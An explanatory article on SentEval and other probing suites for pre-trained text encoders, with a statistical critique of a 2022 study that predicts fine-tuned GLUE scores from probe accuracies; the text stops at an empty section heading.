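# Probing suites such as SentEval as predictors of how useful a pre-trained encoder will be

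## What encoders, probes and the SentEval suite are

An encoder is a pre-trained neural network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that other systems use as input. A search engine compares the vector of a query with the vectors of documents, and a review classifier uses the vector of a review to label it "positive" or "negative". The numbers are unlabelled, so nobody can tell which facts about a sentence a vector holds by looking at it. Probing is the usual way to find out. A researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict one property of a text, such as the tense of its main verb, from the encoder's vectors alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors must contain information correlated with tense. A probing suite is a fixed set of such tests. A well-known one comes with SentEval, a toolkit that researchers at Facebook built in 2017 and 2018.

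Probes need little computing, less than testing an encoder in a real application, because developers usually train the encoder further on the application's own data first. This is why researchers are interested in using probe scores to predict how useful an encoder will be. Some researchers also treat the scores as a measure of how much language the encoder has learned.

### What an encoder outputs

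An encoder cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which outputs one vector per token. The smaller version of BERT, a Google encoder from 2018, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. For a ten-token sentence, the smaller BERT's layers produce 120 vectors. Each vector depends on context, so *bank* has a different vector beside *river* than beside *loan*. In pre-training, BERT mostly filled in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, a task that requires no human labelling.

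Many tests need a single vector for the whole sentence. To get one, researchers average the token vectors, take the largest value in each dimension across tokens (max pooling), or use only the vector of a marker token at the start of the input. The word "representation" covers all of these and means the vector or vectors that an encoder produces for a word or sentence at a given layer.

Researchers can test an encoder on a labelled task in two ways. In a frozen-feature test, they keep the encoder's pre-trained weights fixed and train only a classifier on top of it. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer and train it together with the encoder's weights. The simplest two-way classifier on a 768-number vector has 769 adjustable numbers, while fine-tuning ModernBERT-base, a recent encoder, adjusts 149 million. The downstream task is the one the encoder is ultimately wanted for, and its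 score is usually measured after fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned score reflects both what the encoder's vectors already held and what the further training added. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for freezing the encoder when the aim is to judge pre-training. Probing and fine-tuning also use different data. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) point out in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* that fine-tuning uses examples from the distribution that the deployed system will meet, including edge cases, whereas a probing dataset isolates one ability and can be much smaller. Because of these differences, a probe score and a fine-tuned score can disagree even when both are correct.

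### One probe, step by step

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) includes a tense detection task. Each example is a sentence with a label. "He whistled as he walked home" would be labelled *past*, because an automatic parser tags the verb of its main clause as a past form.

The researcher runs the sentence through the frozen encoder and keeps the resulting sentence vector, *v*. The classifier then turns *v* into a guess. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each number in *v* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

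$$P(\text{past} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot v + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the probabilities fit the labels of 100,000 training sentences. For its main results, the 2018 study used a slightly more complex probe, a multi-layer perceptron, which has a layer of intermediate units between the vector and the guess. The researchers used separate validation data to choose between 50, 100 and 200 units, the sizes listed in the documentation of the *SentEval* code. They then ran the trained probe on 10,000 test sentences. It labeled 90.5% of them correctly for a recurrent encoder, the standard design before BERT, with pre-training on English–German translation and max pooling.

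The 90.5% score is weak evidence that learning to translate put tense into the vectors, because some baselines in the same study come close to it. Always guessing the same tense gives 50.0%, and a classifier that uses only which words occur reaches 77.7%. But a plain average of pre-trained word vectors reaches 89.1%, and the same recurrent network with random weights reaches 89.2%. Training on translation therefore added only 1.3 points. With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of such a score is about 0.3 points, so the gain is larger than sampling noise but still small. The stronger baselines do well because in 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense of the sentence, so a vector that reflects the tense of most of the verbs will do nearly as well as one that singles out the main clause.

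Researchers can train probes on every layer of an encoder. Zhu and colleagues describe training one set of probes per layer for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT whose base version has 12 layers. This gives 12 test accuracies for tense alone. One probing task applied to one layer is called a probe configuration. Ten tasks on 12 layers give 120 configurations, which is a large number of predictors when at most dozens of encoders are available for comparison.

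### The two halves of SentEval

SentEval began as a script for evaluating InferSent, a sentence encoder that Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*. They tested InferSent's vectors on 12 other tasks to see whether they were useful beyond the task it had learned. Conneau and Kiela (2018) then presented the tool in a separate paper, *SentEval*. They objected that every group ran its own pipeline, with its own preprocessing and classifier settings, on datasets small enough for such details to change the outcome. SentEval fixed the datasets and the settings. The user supplies a function that maps a batch of sentences to vectors, and the toolkit runs the evaluation.

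What the March 2018 paper describes are the transfer tasks, application-like tasks on which SentEval tests frozen sentence vectors. Many of them classify single sentences:

- sentiment in film reviews (11,000 examples in one dataset, about 70,000 in another, which also exists in a smaller five-way version)
- product reviews (4,000)
- subjective against objective sentences (10,000)
- opinion polarity of short phrases (11,000)
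- question type (6,000, in six classes)

Others involve judging whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, or how similar they are on a scale from 0 to 5. One task matches captions to images. The code's documentation gives the number of tasks as 17, but its table has 18 rows. The total is 17 if the two-way and five-way versions of the same film-review data are counted as one task.

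For a sentence pair with vectors *u* and *v*, the classifier takes as input the concatenation of *u*, *v*, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product. For the yearly similarity tasks from 2012 to 2016, SentEval instead computes the cosine between each pair's vectors and correlates the results with human ratings, without a classifier. In 2018, averaged word vectors with logistic regression scored 77.4% on the smaller film-review set, InferSent scored 81.1%, and the best system with an encoder trained directly for the task scored 83.1%.

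The 2018 toolkit paper contains no linguistic probing tasks, but its conclusion names them as an interesting direction for future work. They came a few weeks later, in a study by Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, and the code's documentation records their addition under the date "04/22". Because both sets of tasks are in one repository, later papers, including one by Zhu and colleagues, often credit the probing tasks to the toolkit paper. The mistake matters when someone reports "SentEval scores", which can mean an average over sentiment and similarity tasks or an average over linguistic properties. An encoder may do well on one and badly on the other.

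An encoder's probing and transfer results can differ widely. *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations* (Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues, 2022) combines transfer tasks with nine probing tasks (all of the English ones except top constituents) and tests seven encoders on them. Multilingual BERT had the best probing average, 71.4%, but came sixth on sentence classification. All of the scores came from frozen vectors, so fine-tuning cannot explain the difference.

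### The ten probing tasks

The sentences come from a large corpus of books and are 5 to 28 words long. Conneau and colleagues sorted the tasks into surface properties (the first two rows below), syntax (the next three) and semantics (the last five). They acknowledged that the border between syntax and semantics is somewhat arbitrary.

| Task and SentEval's short name | Classes | What the probe must predict | Example |
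|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (SentLen) | 6 | The length band of the sentence | "He whistled as he walked home" (six words): lowest band |
| Word content (WC) | 1,000 | Which one of 1,000 mid-frequency words the sentence contains | If *lantern* is on the list, "She lit the old lantern": *lantern* |
| Tree depth (TreeDepth) | 8 | The depth of the sentence's parse tree, from 5 to 12 | "But right now, for the time being, my past … were my business": 22 tokens in full, yet depth 5 |
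| Top constituents (TopConst) | 20 | The sequence of phrases at the top of the parse tree | "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared.": adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop |
| Bigram shift (BShift) | 2 | Whether two adjacent words have changed places | "What you are doing out there?": yes |
| Tense (Tense) | 2 | The tense of the main verb | "He whistled as he walked home": past |
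| Subject number (SubjNum) | 2 | Whether the main subject is singular or plural | "The dogs near the gate bark": plural |
| Object number (ObjNum) | 2 | Whether the main direct object is singular or plural | "She sold her two horses": plural |
| Semantic odd man out (SOMO) | 2 | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one | "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful": yes (originally *ploy*) |
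| Coordination inversion (CoordInv) | 2 | Whether two coordinate clauses have changed places | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories": yes |

Every task has 100,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test sentences, for a total of 1.2 million labelled items across the suite. The word content task still has only about 100 training sentences per word. The paper describes all the sets as balanced across classes, but it reports that always guessing the most common class scores 20.0% on sentence length, where six equal classes would give 16.7%, and 17.9% on tree depth, where eight would give 12.5%. The reported scores are a safer baseline than those calculated by assuming equal classes.

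Much of the tasks' design is meant to prevent shortcuts. In the tense task, no verb form that determines the label appears in both the training and test sentences. The same is true of the nouns in the two number tasks. Sentences for the tree depth task are sampled to remove the natural correlation between tree depth and sentence length. In semantic odd man out, the replacement word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs, so counting rare pairs does not reveal it.

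The labels for tree depth, top constituents, tense and the two number tasks come from an automatic parser, which makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences per task and found between 84% and 88% of the parser's annotations correct. The paper gives these shares as upper bounds on reasonable performance, but an encoder trained to produce the same parser's trees scored 95.1% on subject number, where the bound was 88.0%, probably by reproducing the parser's mistakes. For bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, the bounds (98.0%, 81.2% and 85.0%) come from crowd workers who judged 1,000 sentences for acceptability.

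A probe score also depends on how the encoder's states are combined into one sentence vector. With the translation-trained network from the tense example, the probe for odd man out scored 51.5%, barely above chance, when the sentence vector was the network's last state, and 73.4% with max pooling. With random weights, the scores were almost the same, at 51.1% and 73.3%. The method of combining states therefore explained nearly all the variation in scores on that task, and a comparison of two encoders that pool differently could mistake this effect for a difference in what they learned.

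### GLUE, SuperGLUE, edge probing and BLiMP

GLUE, the usual source of fine-tuned scores, is a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from nine English tasks. Two concern single sentences: grammatical acceptability (CoLA, 8,500 training examples) and film-review sentiment (SST-2, 67,000). Three concern similarity and paraphrase (MRPC, STS-B and QQP), and four concern inference from one text to another (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI). Training sets range from 634 examples to 393,000, and the headline score is the plain average over tasks. Unlike SentEval, which accepts only systems that turn a sentence into a vector, GLUE lets developers fine-tune the whole network and have it process both sentences of a pair together. Wang, Singh and colleagues also found that SentEval had too many sentiment tasks and that some of its tasks were close to solved. Because SST-2, MRPC and STS-B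 appear in both collections, a score on one of them means little without knowing whether the encoder was frozen.

Systems improved quickly on GLUE, and by early July 2019 the best scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans. In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks. It kept two GLUE tasks and added question answering, causal reasoning and word-sense tasks, some with very little training data (as few as 250 examples).

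Edge probing tests the vectors for words and phrases rather than whole sentences. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) marked one or two spans in a sentence and trained a small network to label them using only the frozen vectors inside those spans. Any information the network uses about the rest of the sentence must therefore have reached those vectors through the encoder. In "Mary pushed John", for instance, the correct label for the spans *Mary* and *pushed* marks Mary as the pusher. The suite has eight tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, named-entity labelling and coreference, which means deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The encoders tested did clearly better than context-free word vectors on syntactic tasks but only slightly better on semantic ones.

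*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests language models without a probe. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The sets cover 12 areas of English grammar. A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. No classifier is trained on labelled examples, so a good score cannot come from such training. GPT-2, the best model in the original study, scored 81.5%, against 88.6% for individual human judges. Those model scores are now dated, but the test became a standard one. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its template-made sentences for their low structural variety and often implausible meanings.

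### How researchers compare encoders in 2026

Recent papers still evaluate encoders on GLUE, although the models it was built for have fallen out of use. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) reports fine-tuned GLUE scores for a range of encoders, including 88.4 for ModernBERT-base and 86.0 for a new model about a fifth its size. It also reports results on MTEB, a collection of tasks for text embeddings, and on XTREME, which tests transfer between languages. *UltraBERT* (2026) pairs GLUE with SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a passage) and BEIR (document retrieval). Evaluations give retrieval a lot of weight because it has become a main use of encoders. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), for example, compares Polish encoders on 41 retrieval tasks and on long documents.

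MTEB is the current benchmark most similar to SentEval's transfer half, since it scores the vectors as the encoder produces them. SentEval's repository was last changed in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, but some of its methods are still used elsewhere. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) trains small classifiers on frozen encoders for five GLUE tasks and, for most of the sentence pairs, combines the two vectors as SentEval does, using their difference and product. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* reports that a frozen GLUE evaluation of a 250-million-parameter encoder, using linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers, takes under five minutes on one GPU.

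Linguistic probing suites are also still used, mostly to supplement other benchmarks. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) tested a new encoder design on GLUE, MTEB and SQuAD, and then on Flash-Holmes, a probing benchmark of 65 linguistic phenomena. The design improved probe results on 42 of the 65. Its GLUE average was 0.78, against 0.79 for the best conventional encoder in the comparison.

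Interest in predicting an encoder's usefulness with little compute has, if anything, grown. The most obvious predictor is pre-training loss, the error on the hidden-word task, which developers get without extra work. In *UltraBERT*'s experiments, which used up to 8.8 trillion tokens of training text, fine-tuned scores stopped improving with more text and did not directly follow the loss.

### Three claims about probe scores

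People who say that a probing suite "predicts" an encoder's quality may be making any of three claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The ranking claim is that an encoder with higher probe scores will also do better on downstream tasks than one with lower scores. The claim is only about order, so a rank correlation across many encoders can test it. If the claim holds, probe scores are enough for someone who only wants to choose among candidates.

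The forecasting claim is that probe scores can predict an encoder's fine-tuned score with a small error. Suppose three encoders have probe scores of 70, 75 and 80 and fine-tuned scores of 80, 81 and 92. The probe scores rank the encoders correctly, but a straight line through the first two predicts 82 for the third, which is ten points too low. A fair test uses encoders that were not used to fit the formula. How small the error must be depends on how much the encoders differ. A forecast accurate to within two points is too imprecise for choosing between encoders that differ by one point, as those of Lequeu and colleagues do on GLUE. Zhu and colleagues make a forecasting claim, reporting prediction errors 40% to 80% below those of a baseline.

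Finally, the competence claim is that probe scores measure linguistic competence, meaning knowledge of a language as distinct from its use on a given occasion. This goes beyond any prediction of future scores because it is about what the scores represent.

Psychologists who design tests distinguish predictive validity from construct validity. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a later outcome. The ranking and forecasting claims are both claims of predictive validity, and the forecasting claim is the stronger one. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after, and the competence claim depends on it. Neither kind of validity guarantees the other. In the 2018 study by Conneau and colleagues, scores on the word content task correlated positively with scores on every transfer task, although they describe the task as requiring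 no linguistic knowledge. A perfect test of grammar, meanwhile, would not predict performance on a task that can be done by spotting a few telling words.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE, a downstream benchmark made up of nine particular datasets, came to be treated as a general marker of progress in language understanding. If GLUE doesn't deserve this status, a probing suite could predict GLUE scores very well without showing how much either has to do with understanding language.

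## Predicting fine-tuned GLUE scores from SentEval probes

The most direct test of the forecasting claim is a study that Zhu and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in December 2022. They fitted a formula that predicts a GLUE score from SentEval probe accuracies, and reported error reductions of 40% to 80% using only three accuracies. These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a new encoder, because the 25 models in the study descend from only five encoders and the researchers picked the three accuracies from 95,284 possible combinations. For four of the six GLUE tasks, the relationship between probe accuracies and GLUE scores is too strong to be an accident of that search. It may still depend more on which encoder a model descends from than on the linguistic properties that the probes test.

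### Twenty-five models from five encoders

The study uses the base versions of five encoders, each with 12 layers. RoBERTa was trained on 160 gigabytes of English text, and XLM-RoBERTa on 2.5 terabytes of web text in more than 100 languages. ALBERT shares one set of weights across its layers, DeBERTa handles a word's content and position separately, and XLNet is trained to predict words in many different orders.

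Five encoders are too few for a regression, so Zhu and colleagues made more by damaging four of them. They continued each one's masked language modelling on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 steps. They left XLNet alone because its pre-training already involves reordered text. The four originals, their 20 damaged versions and XLNet make 25 models.

The researchers fine-tuned every model on six GLUE tasks that each have two possible answers: RTE (entailment), CoLA (acceptability), MRPC (paraphrase), SST-2 (sentiment), QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and QQP (whether two Quora questions mean the same thing).

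GLUE's test labels are private, so they used scores on the development set, the labelled data provided for tuning. They tried six learning rates and kept the best score. They used a single random seed throughout, although they acknowledge that seeds can change fine-tuned scores a lot.

They probed the models with seven of SentEval's ten tasks, leaving out sentence length, word content and top constituents, and sampled 1,200 examples per class. For each task and layer, they trained seven kinds of classifier on the first token's vector, chose the one with the best validation accuracy and recorded its test accuracy. With seven tasks and 12 layers, each model has 84 probe accuracies, along with six fine-tuned scores.

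The study left out the word content probe, which would have been a useful control because it requires no linguistic knowledge. If it predicted GLUE scores as well as tense or tree depth does, a linguistic explanation of the predictions would be much less convincing.

### The regression and the error measure

The formula is an ordinary linear regression. For model *k*, write $S_1^{(k)}, \dots, S_N^{(k)}$ for the probe accuracies that serve as predictors and $A^{(k)}$ for the fine-tuned score on one GLUE task. The predicted score is a weighted sum plus a constant:

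$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = \theta_0 + \theta_1 S_1^{(k)} + \dots + \theta_N S_N^{(k)}$$

The regression picks the weights that make the squared errors, added up over the models, as small as possible. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) then expresses the typical miss in the same units as the score:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\hat{A}^{(k)} - A^{(k)}\right)^2}$$

Here *K* is the number of models. A small RMSE is not impressive in itself, because the models may hardly differ on a task, and because a regression with many predictors and few cases can fit almost anything. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the same regression with random numbers from a normal distribution in place of the probe accuracies. They call the resulting error $\text{RMSE}_c$ and report the percentage by which the probes improve on it:

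$$\text{RMSE reduction} = \frac{\text{RMSE}_c - \text{RMSE}}{\text{RMSE}_c} \times 100$$

Suppose the regression on probes misses the scores of four models by 1, −1, 2 and −2 points. Its RMSE is the square root of (1 + 1 + 4 + 4)/4, or 1.58. If the regression on random numbers misses by 3, −3, 4 and −4 points, its RMSE is 3.54, so using the probes reduces RMSE by 55%. A reduction of zero means the probes predict no better than random numbers, and a negative reduction means they predict worse.

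### How much error the probes removed

The first experiment used a single probing task's accuracy at each of the 12 layers as predictors. Averaged over the six GLUE tasks, the reductions ranged from 38% for tense to 43% for object number, so no probing task stands out. The best predictor varied by GLUE task: subject number for CoLA and QNLI, tense for QQP, and bigram shift for MRPC.

In the second, the researchers tried every set of three of the 84 configurations and reported the best set for each GLUE task. The table shows both results. Its last column gives the typical error in points (hundredths of the score), first with the best three configurations and then with three columns of noise. The noise errors are calculated from the errors and reductions given in the paper.

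| GLUE task | One probing task, all layers: worst to best reduction | Best three configurations: reduction | Which three (task and layer) | Error in points: probes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | −19.66% to 30.90% | 41.69% | CoordInv 1, TreeDepth 1, BShift 12 | 3.3, 5.7 |
| CoLA | 44.20% to 78.56% | 75.66% | ObjNum 2, SubjNum 2, TreeDepth 12 | 0.5, 2.2 |
| MRPC | 9.54% to 53.18% | 47.56% | TreeDepth 1, SOMO 4, ObjNum 7 | 1.5, 2.8 |
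| SST-2 | 22.29% to 53.15% | 72.59% | SubjNum 1, BShift 3, CoordInv 10 | 0.3, 1.0 |
| QNLI | 38.64% to 64.74% | 80.52% | SubjNum 2, Tense 8, CoordInv 9 | 0.2, 1.0 |
| QQP | 51.50% to 75.58% | 76.77% | TreeDepth 6, Tense 8, Tense 12 | 1.3, 5.4 |

The largest reduction is on QNLI, where the error falls from about one point to a fifth of a point. The 25 models' QNLI scores differ so little, even after the scrambling, that noise alone predicts them to within a point.

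The probes predicted RTE scores poorly. Only semantic odd man out reduced the error substantially. Five of the other six tasks reduced it by between 2% and 7%, and subject number increased it by nearly 20%. Zhu and colleagues connect this with the kind of ability involved, remarking that the two tasks about grammatical number fail to predict entailment, but tense, tree depth, bigram shift and coordination inversion hardly do better. A simpler explanation is that RTE scores are noisy. The development set has 277 examples, so an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of almost three points, and no predictor can be expected to have an error much below that on fresh examples.

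The reduction measure also favours small sets of predictors, so a higher reduction doesn't always go with a smaller error. For RTE, the 12 layers of semantic odd man out leave an error of 2.7 points, which is lower than the 3.3 points of the best three configurations. Yet the reduction is 30.90% for the 12 layers and 41.69% for the three, because reduction is measured against a noise baseline, and 12 columns of noise fit the scores better than three do. This is a reasonable correction for the number of predictors.

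### What the probes save

Fine-tuning a model on the six tasks took about 30 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Probing it took an estimated 0.7 GPU-hours to compute the vectors and 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor to train the classifiers. Probing therefore used roughly one-fortieth of the GPU time, though this comparison has some qualifications.

The 1.3 hours cover one kind of classifier. The main results used the best of seven kinds, and training all seven took about 16 processor-hours per model. The time saved also varies widely across tasks. Fine-tuning on QQP alone took 18 of the GPU-hours, and QNLI and SST-2 took most of the rest, while RTE took 16 minutes and MRPC 17. Computing the vectors for the probes takes 40 minutes. Fine-tuning an encoder on RTE or MRPC therefore takes less GPU time than probing it, and these are the two tasks that the probes predict worst.

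Fitting the regression also requires fine-tuned scores. Fine-tuning 25 models at 30 GPU-hours each takes about 750 GPU-hours, all of it before the formula can be used. This is worthwhile for a developer who will screen many similar encoders or many checkpoints of one training run. Zhu and colleagues suggest screening checkpoints to choose which one to continue from.

### Whether the errors are forecasting errors

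The paper describes using five-fold cross-validation for all its RMSE values, which means dividing the 25 models into five groups and predicting each group with weights fitted on the other four. However, the published numbers look like errors on the same models that the regression was fitted to.

The noise baselines show this. When a regression is tested on the same cases it was fitted to, extra predictors always reduce the error, even if they are useless. With 25 models, three columns of noise explain on average 3/24 of the variance in the scores and 12 columns explain 12/24, so the in-sample error should be about 25% lower with 12 columns than with three. On held-out models the effect reverses, because every useless weight adds error. With 20 models to learn from, theory gives a held-out error about 58% higher with 12 columns of noise than with three.

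Dividing each published error by one minus its reduction gives the baseline that the reduction was measured against. For RTE, the baseline is 0.057 with three noise features and averages 0.040 with 12. The 12-feature baseline is lower on all six tasks, by 8% to 30%.

A second comparison also suggests that the errors are in-sample. Zhu and colleagues drew the noise features 100 times and measured how much the baseline error varied, as a percentage of its mean. Averaged over the tasks, the variation was 5.4% for three features, 9.5% for seven and 14.7% for 12. The theoretical values for an in-sample fit with 25 cases are 5.5%, 9.3% and 14.5%. This agreement is hard to explain if the errors came from held-out models. The reductions of 40% to 80% most likely describe how closely a formula can fit 25 known models, which is a weaker result than predicting the scores of a new one.

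### Models that share a parent

The 25 models are not independent cases, for two reasons, so even an error measured on properly held-out data would be hard to interpret.

One possible explanation is that continued training on scrambled text damages an encoder in many ways at once, lowering both its tense probe accuracy and its MRPC score. The two would then be correlated across the six versions of RoBERTa even if fine-tuning for MRPC made no use of tense.

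The evidence that scrambling produced the results is mixed, though. Scrambling lowered fine-tuned scores most on RTE and MRPC. If a common decline were the main reason probes predict GLUE, these two tasks should be the easiest to predict, but they are the hardest. Both tasks are small, so noise in their scores could explain part of this. The paper doesn't report probe accuracies by number of scrambling steps, so it is unclear how far they fell along with the fine-tuned scores.

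The other link between the models is descent, for which the evidence is stronger. On QQP, RoBERTa and its scrambled versions all score above 0.90, while most other models score around 0.80. Nearly all the variation in QQP scores in this sample is therefore between RoBERTas and other models. Any number that is similar within a family and different between families would predict these scores. Vocabulary size, for instance, is the same for all six RoBERTas, but it doesn't measure how well they encode tense.

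Random noise is a weak baseline here because it is drawn separately for each model. Unlike probe accuracies, it can't capture the similarity between scores of models in the same family. A stronger baseline would predict each score from the model's family and the number of scrambling steps, which are known without probing. Beating that baseline would show that the probes add predictive information.

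### The check for family resemblance

Zhu and colleagues tried to rule out this difficulty by testing whether a classifier could tell from three probe accuracies which of the five encoders a model came from. The best accuracy for any set of three probes, under five-fold cross-validation, was 0.08, or two of the 25 models. Always answering "RoBERTa" would be right for six, an accuracy of 0.24. They concluded that the scrambling had made the models sufficiently distinct.

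But 0.08 is too low to support that conclusion. If the probe accuracies carried no information about family, the classifier would be guessing, and the results for different sets would scatter around the success rate of a guess, with some high by luck. A guesser who is right 24% of the time would get about 16 of the 25 models right on the best of 95,284 independent attempts. A maximum of two correct means that something in the procedure pushed the classifier away from the right answer.

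The way the models were grouped could have caused this. If they were listed by family and cut into five consecutive blocks, holding out the first five RoBERTas would leave one RoBERTa in the training data, alongside six models from each of three other families. Probe accuracies differ too little to have much effect on a logistic regression with standard settings, so it mostly predicts the most common family in its training data. That family necessarily has few or no members in the held-out block. Under this arrangement, always predicting the most common training family gets all 25 models wrong, and a little information from the probes could raise the score to one or two. The paper does not say how the groups were formed, so this is a conjecture, but it would produce scores close to those reported.

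The researchers also report that probe accuracies identify the family significantly better than random features do, by 0.0027 on average. But the significance test treats heavily overlapping sets drawn from the same 25 models as independent observations. This gives it 571,703 degrees of freedom, one less than six times the number of sets, so almost any difference would be statistically significant.

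The QQP result contradicts the check more directly. With the best three configurations, the formula predicts QQP scores with a typical error of 1.3 points, and the gap between the RoBERTas and most other models is about ten points. Calling every model with a predicted score above 0.85 a RoBERTa would therefore usually be right, so three probe accuracies do contain a good deal of information about a model's family, at least for these 25 models.

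### Choosing three configurations out of 84

The headline result depends on a search. From 84 configurations one can form

$$\binom{84}{3} = \frac{84 \times 83 \times 82}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 95{,}284$$

different triples, and for each GLUE task the researchers reported the one with the largest reduction. They describe no equal search over random features. The best of 95,284 probe triples thus competes with an ordinary noise triple.

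Statisticians have known for decades that such a search can fit noise. Foster and Stine (2006), in *Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression*, modelled the monthly returns on McDonald's shares over four years. Their 51 candidate predictors were the return on the stock market as a whole and 50 sets of random numbers. An automatic procedure selected 17 of the 51, and the resulting model explained 91% of the variance.

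This problem is called Freedman's paradox, after a 1983 paper by the statistician David Freedman. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2009), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, attribute it to choosing a single best model with a small sample and then drawing conclusions as if there had been no choice, rather than to any one selection method. They also showed that selection can inflate estimates of real effects. In their simulation with 40 observations, a variable whose true weight was 0.05 had an average weight of 0.168 when the procedure selected it, because it was selected mainly in samples that exaggerated its effect.

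The following calculation, which is not from the paper, illustrates how much the search could have contributed here. It assumes that the errors are in-sample, that all probe accuracies are pure noise, and that the 95,284 triples are independent. With *k* = 3 predictors and *n* = 25 models, the R² of one triple then follows a beta distribution with parameters *k*/2 = 1.5 and (*n* − *k* − 1)/2 = 10.5. Its average is 0.125. About one triple in 95,284 exceeds 0.70, so the best triple will typically reach about that value.

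To turn this into an RMSE reduction, compare the error that remains with that of an average noise draw. If always predicting the mean score has an error of 1, the best triple has an error of √(1 − 0.70) = 0.548 and the average noise triple one of 0.934:

$$1 - \frac{0.548}{0.934} \approx 0.41$$

A search through worthless predictors would thus typically show a reduction of 41%, and one search in 20 would show 49% or more.

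Of the three assumptions, in-sample fitting matters least. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out each model in turn, the error on a model equals its in-sample error divided by one minus a quantity called leverage. Leverage averages 4/25 for every triple, so the errors of the best triple and of an ordinary one grow by about the same factor, and their ratio barely changes. Cross-validation protects against selection only if the selection is repeated on each training set. A 2019 simulation study, *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, found the same with classifiers on pure noise. Their scores were too optimistic when selection and testing shared data, but stayed at chance level when selection took place in an inner loop and testing in an outer one.

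Independence matters more, because the triples overlap and the accuracies of one probing task at neighbouring layers are probably similar. The 95,284 triples therefore offer fewer than 95,284 separate chances of a lucky fit. Foster and Stine give a correction for overlap that earlier researchers had derived from simulations. It shrinks the search to the equivalent of about 1,040 independent triples. The typical best R² then falls to 0.53 and the reduction to 27%, and noise would produce a reduction above 37% one time in 20.

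Similarities between related models have the opposite effect, because they reduce the number of independent cases. In a 1980s simulation study, *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, Kennedy found that sample size affected the inflation from subset selection much more than the number of predictors did. As a rough guide, if the 25 models carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, the original calculation would give a typical reduction of 63% from noise. With ten independent models it would give 84%, which is more than any result in the study.

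Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers also tried a set of seven predictors, one layer per probing task, chosen by an analysis of variance on all 25 models. This set reduced the error by 43% on average, but they excluded it when they looked for the highest reductions because, as they noted, the choice of layers had used information from the validation data. The search over triples has the same defect, since it ranks triples by the same figure that the paper then reports.

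The selected triples are also unstable. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the search with probes trained on a third as much data, only two of the 18 winning configurations stayed the same, though the reductions were about as large. Many triples seem to fit the scores about equally well, so the table does not show that tree depth at layer 6, for example, has a special connection with duplicate questions.

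### The results that survive

If the 25 models count as 25 separate cases, selection from noise cannot explain the best-triple results for CoLA, SST-2, QNLI and QQP. Their reductions of 73% to 81% are far above the 49% that a search through noise would reach one time in 20. The 42% reduction for RTE is almost exactly what the search would typically produce from independent noise triples, and the 48% reduction for MRPC is just below the one-in-20 level. Both exceed the 37% that applies after correcting for overlap, so they may reflect a real effect, but the study can't show that they do.

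The results that use all 12 layers of one probing task are better evidence in this respect, because they did not depend on a search over triples. For CoLA, QNLI and QQP, all seven probing tasks reduced the error by at least 38%. Twelve columns of noise would improve on their own average by that much less than once in 100 draws. For RTE, the only notable result is the 31% reduction from semantic odd man out. Noise would match that about once in 40 draws, and the chance of at least one match in seven tries, one for each probing task, is roughly one in six.

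None of these comparisons removes the effect of model family. Twelve predictors and a constant can fit any 13 cases perfectly, whatever the predictors are, so the results with all layers would be meaningless if the sample amounted to 13 or fewer independent models. The findings therefore apply only to these five encoders and their damaged copies, whose probe accuracies and fine-tuned scores are strongly related on four of the six tasks.

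Zhu and colleagues needed six to eight minutes per GLUE task to search all triples on a laptop, so repeating the search on noise would be easy. One could shuffle the fine-tuned scores among the models and search again for the best triple, and 100 repetitions would take about 11 hours per task. Shuffling has an advantage over drawing random numbers because it keeps the real probe accuracies and all the correlations between them. But it would still break up the model families, so it would test only whether the search found a good triple by luck.

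### Testing on unseen encoders

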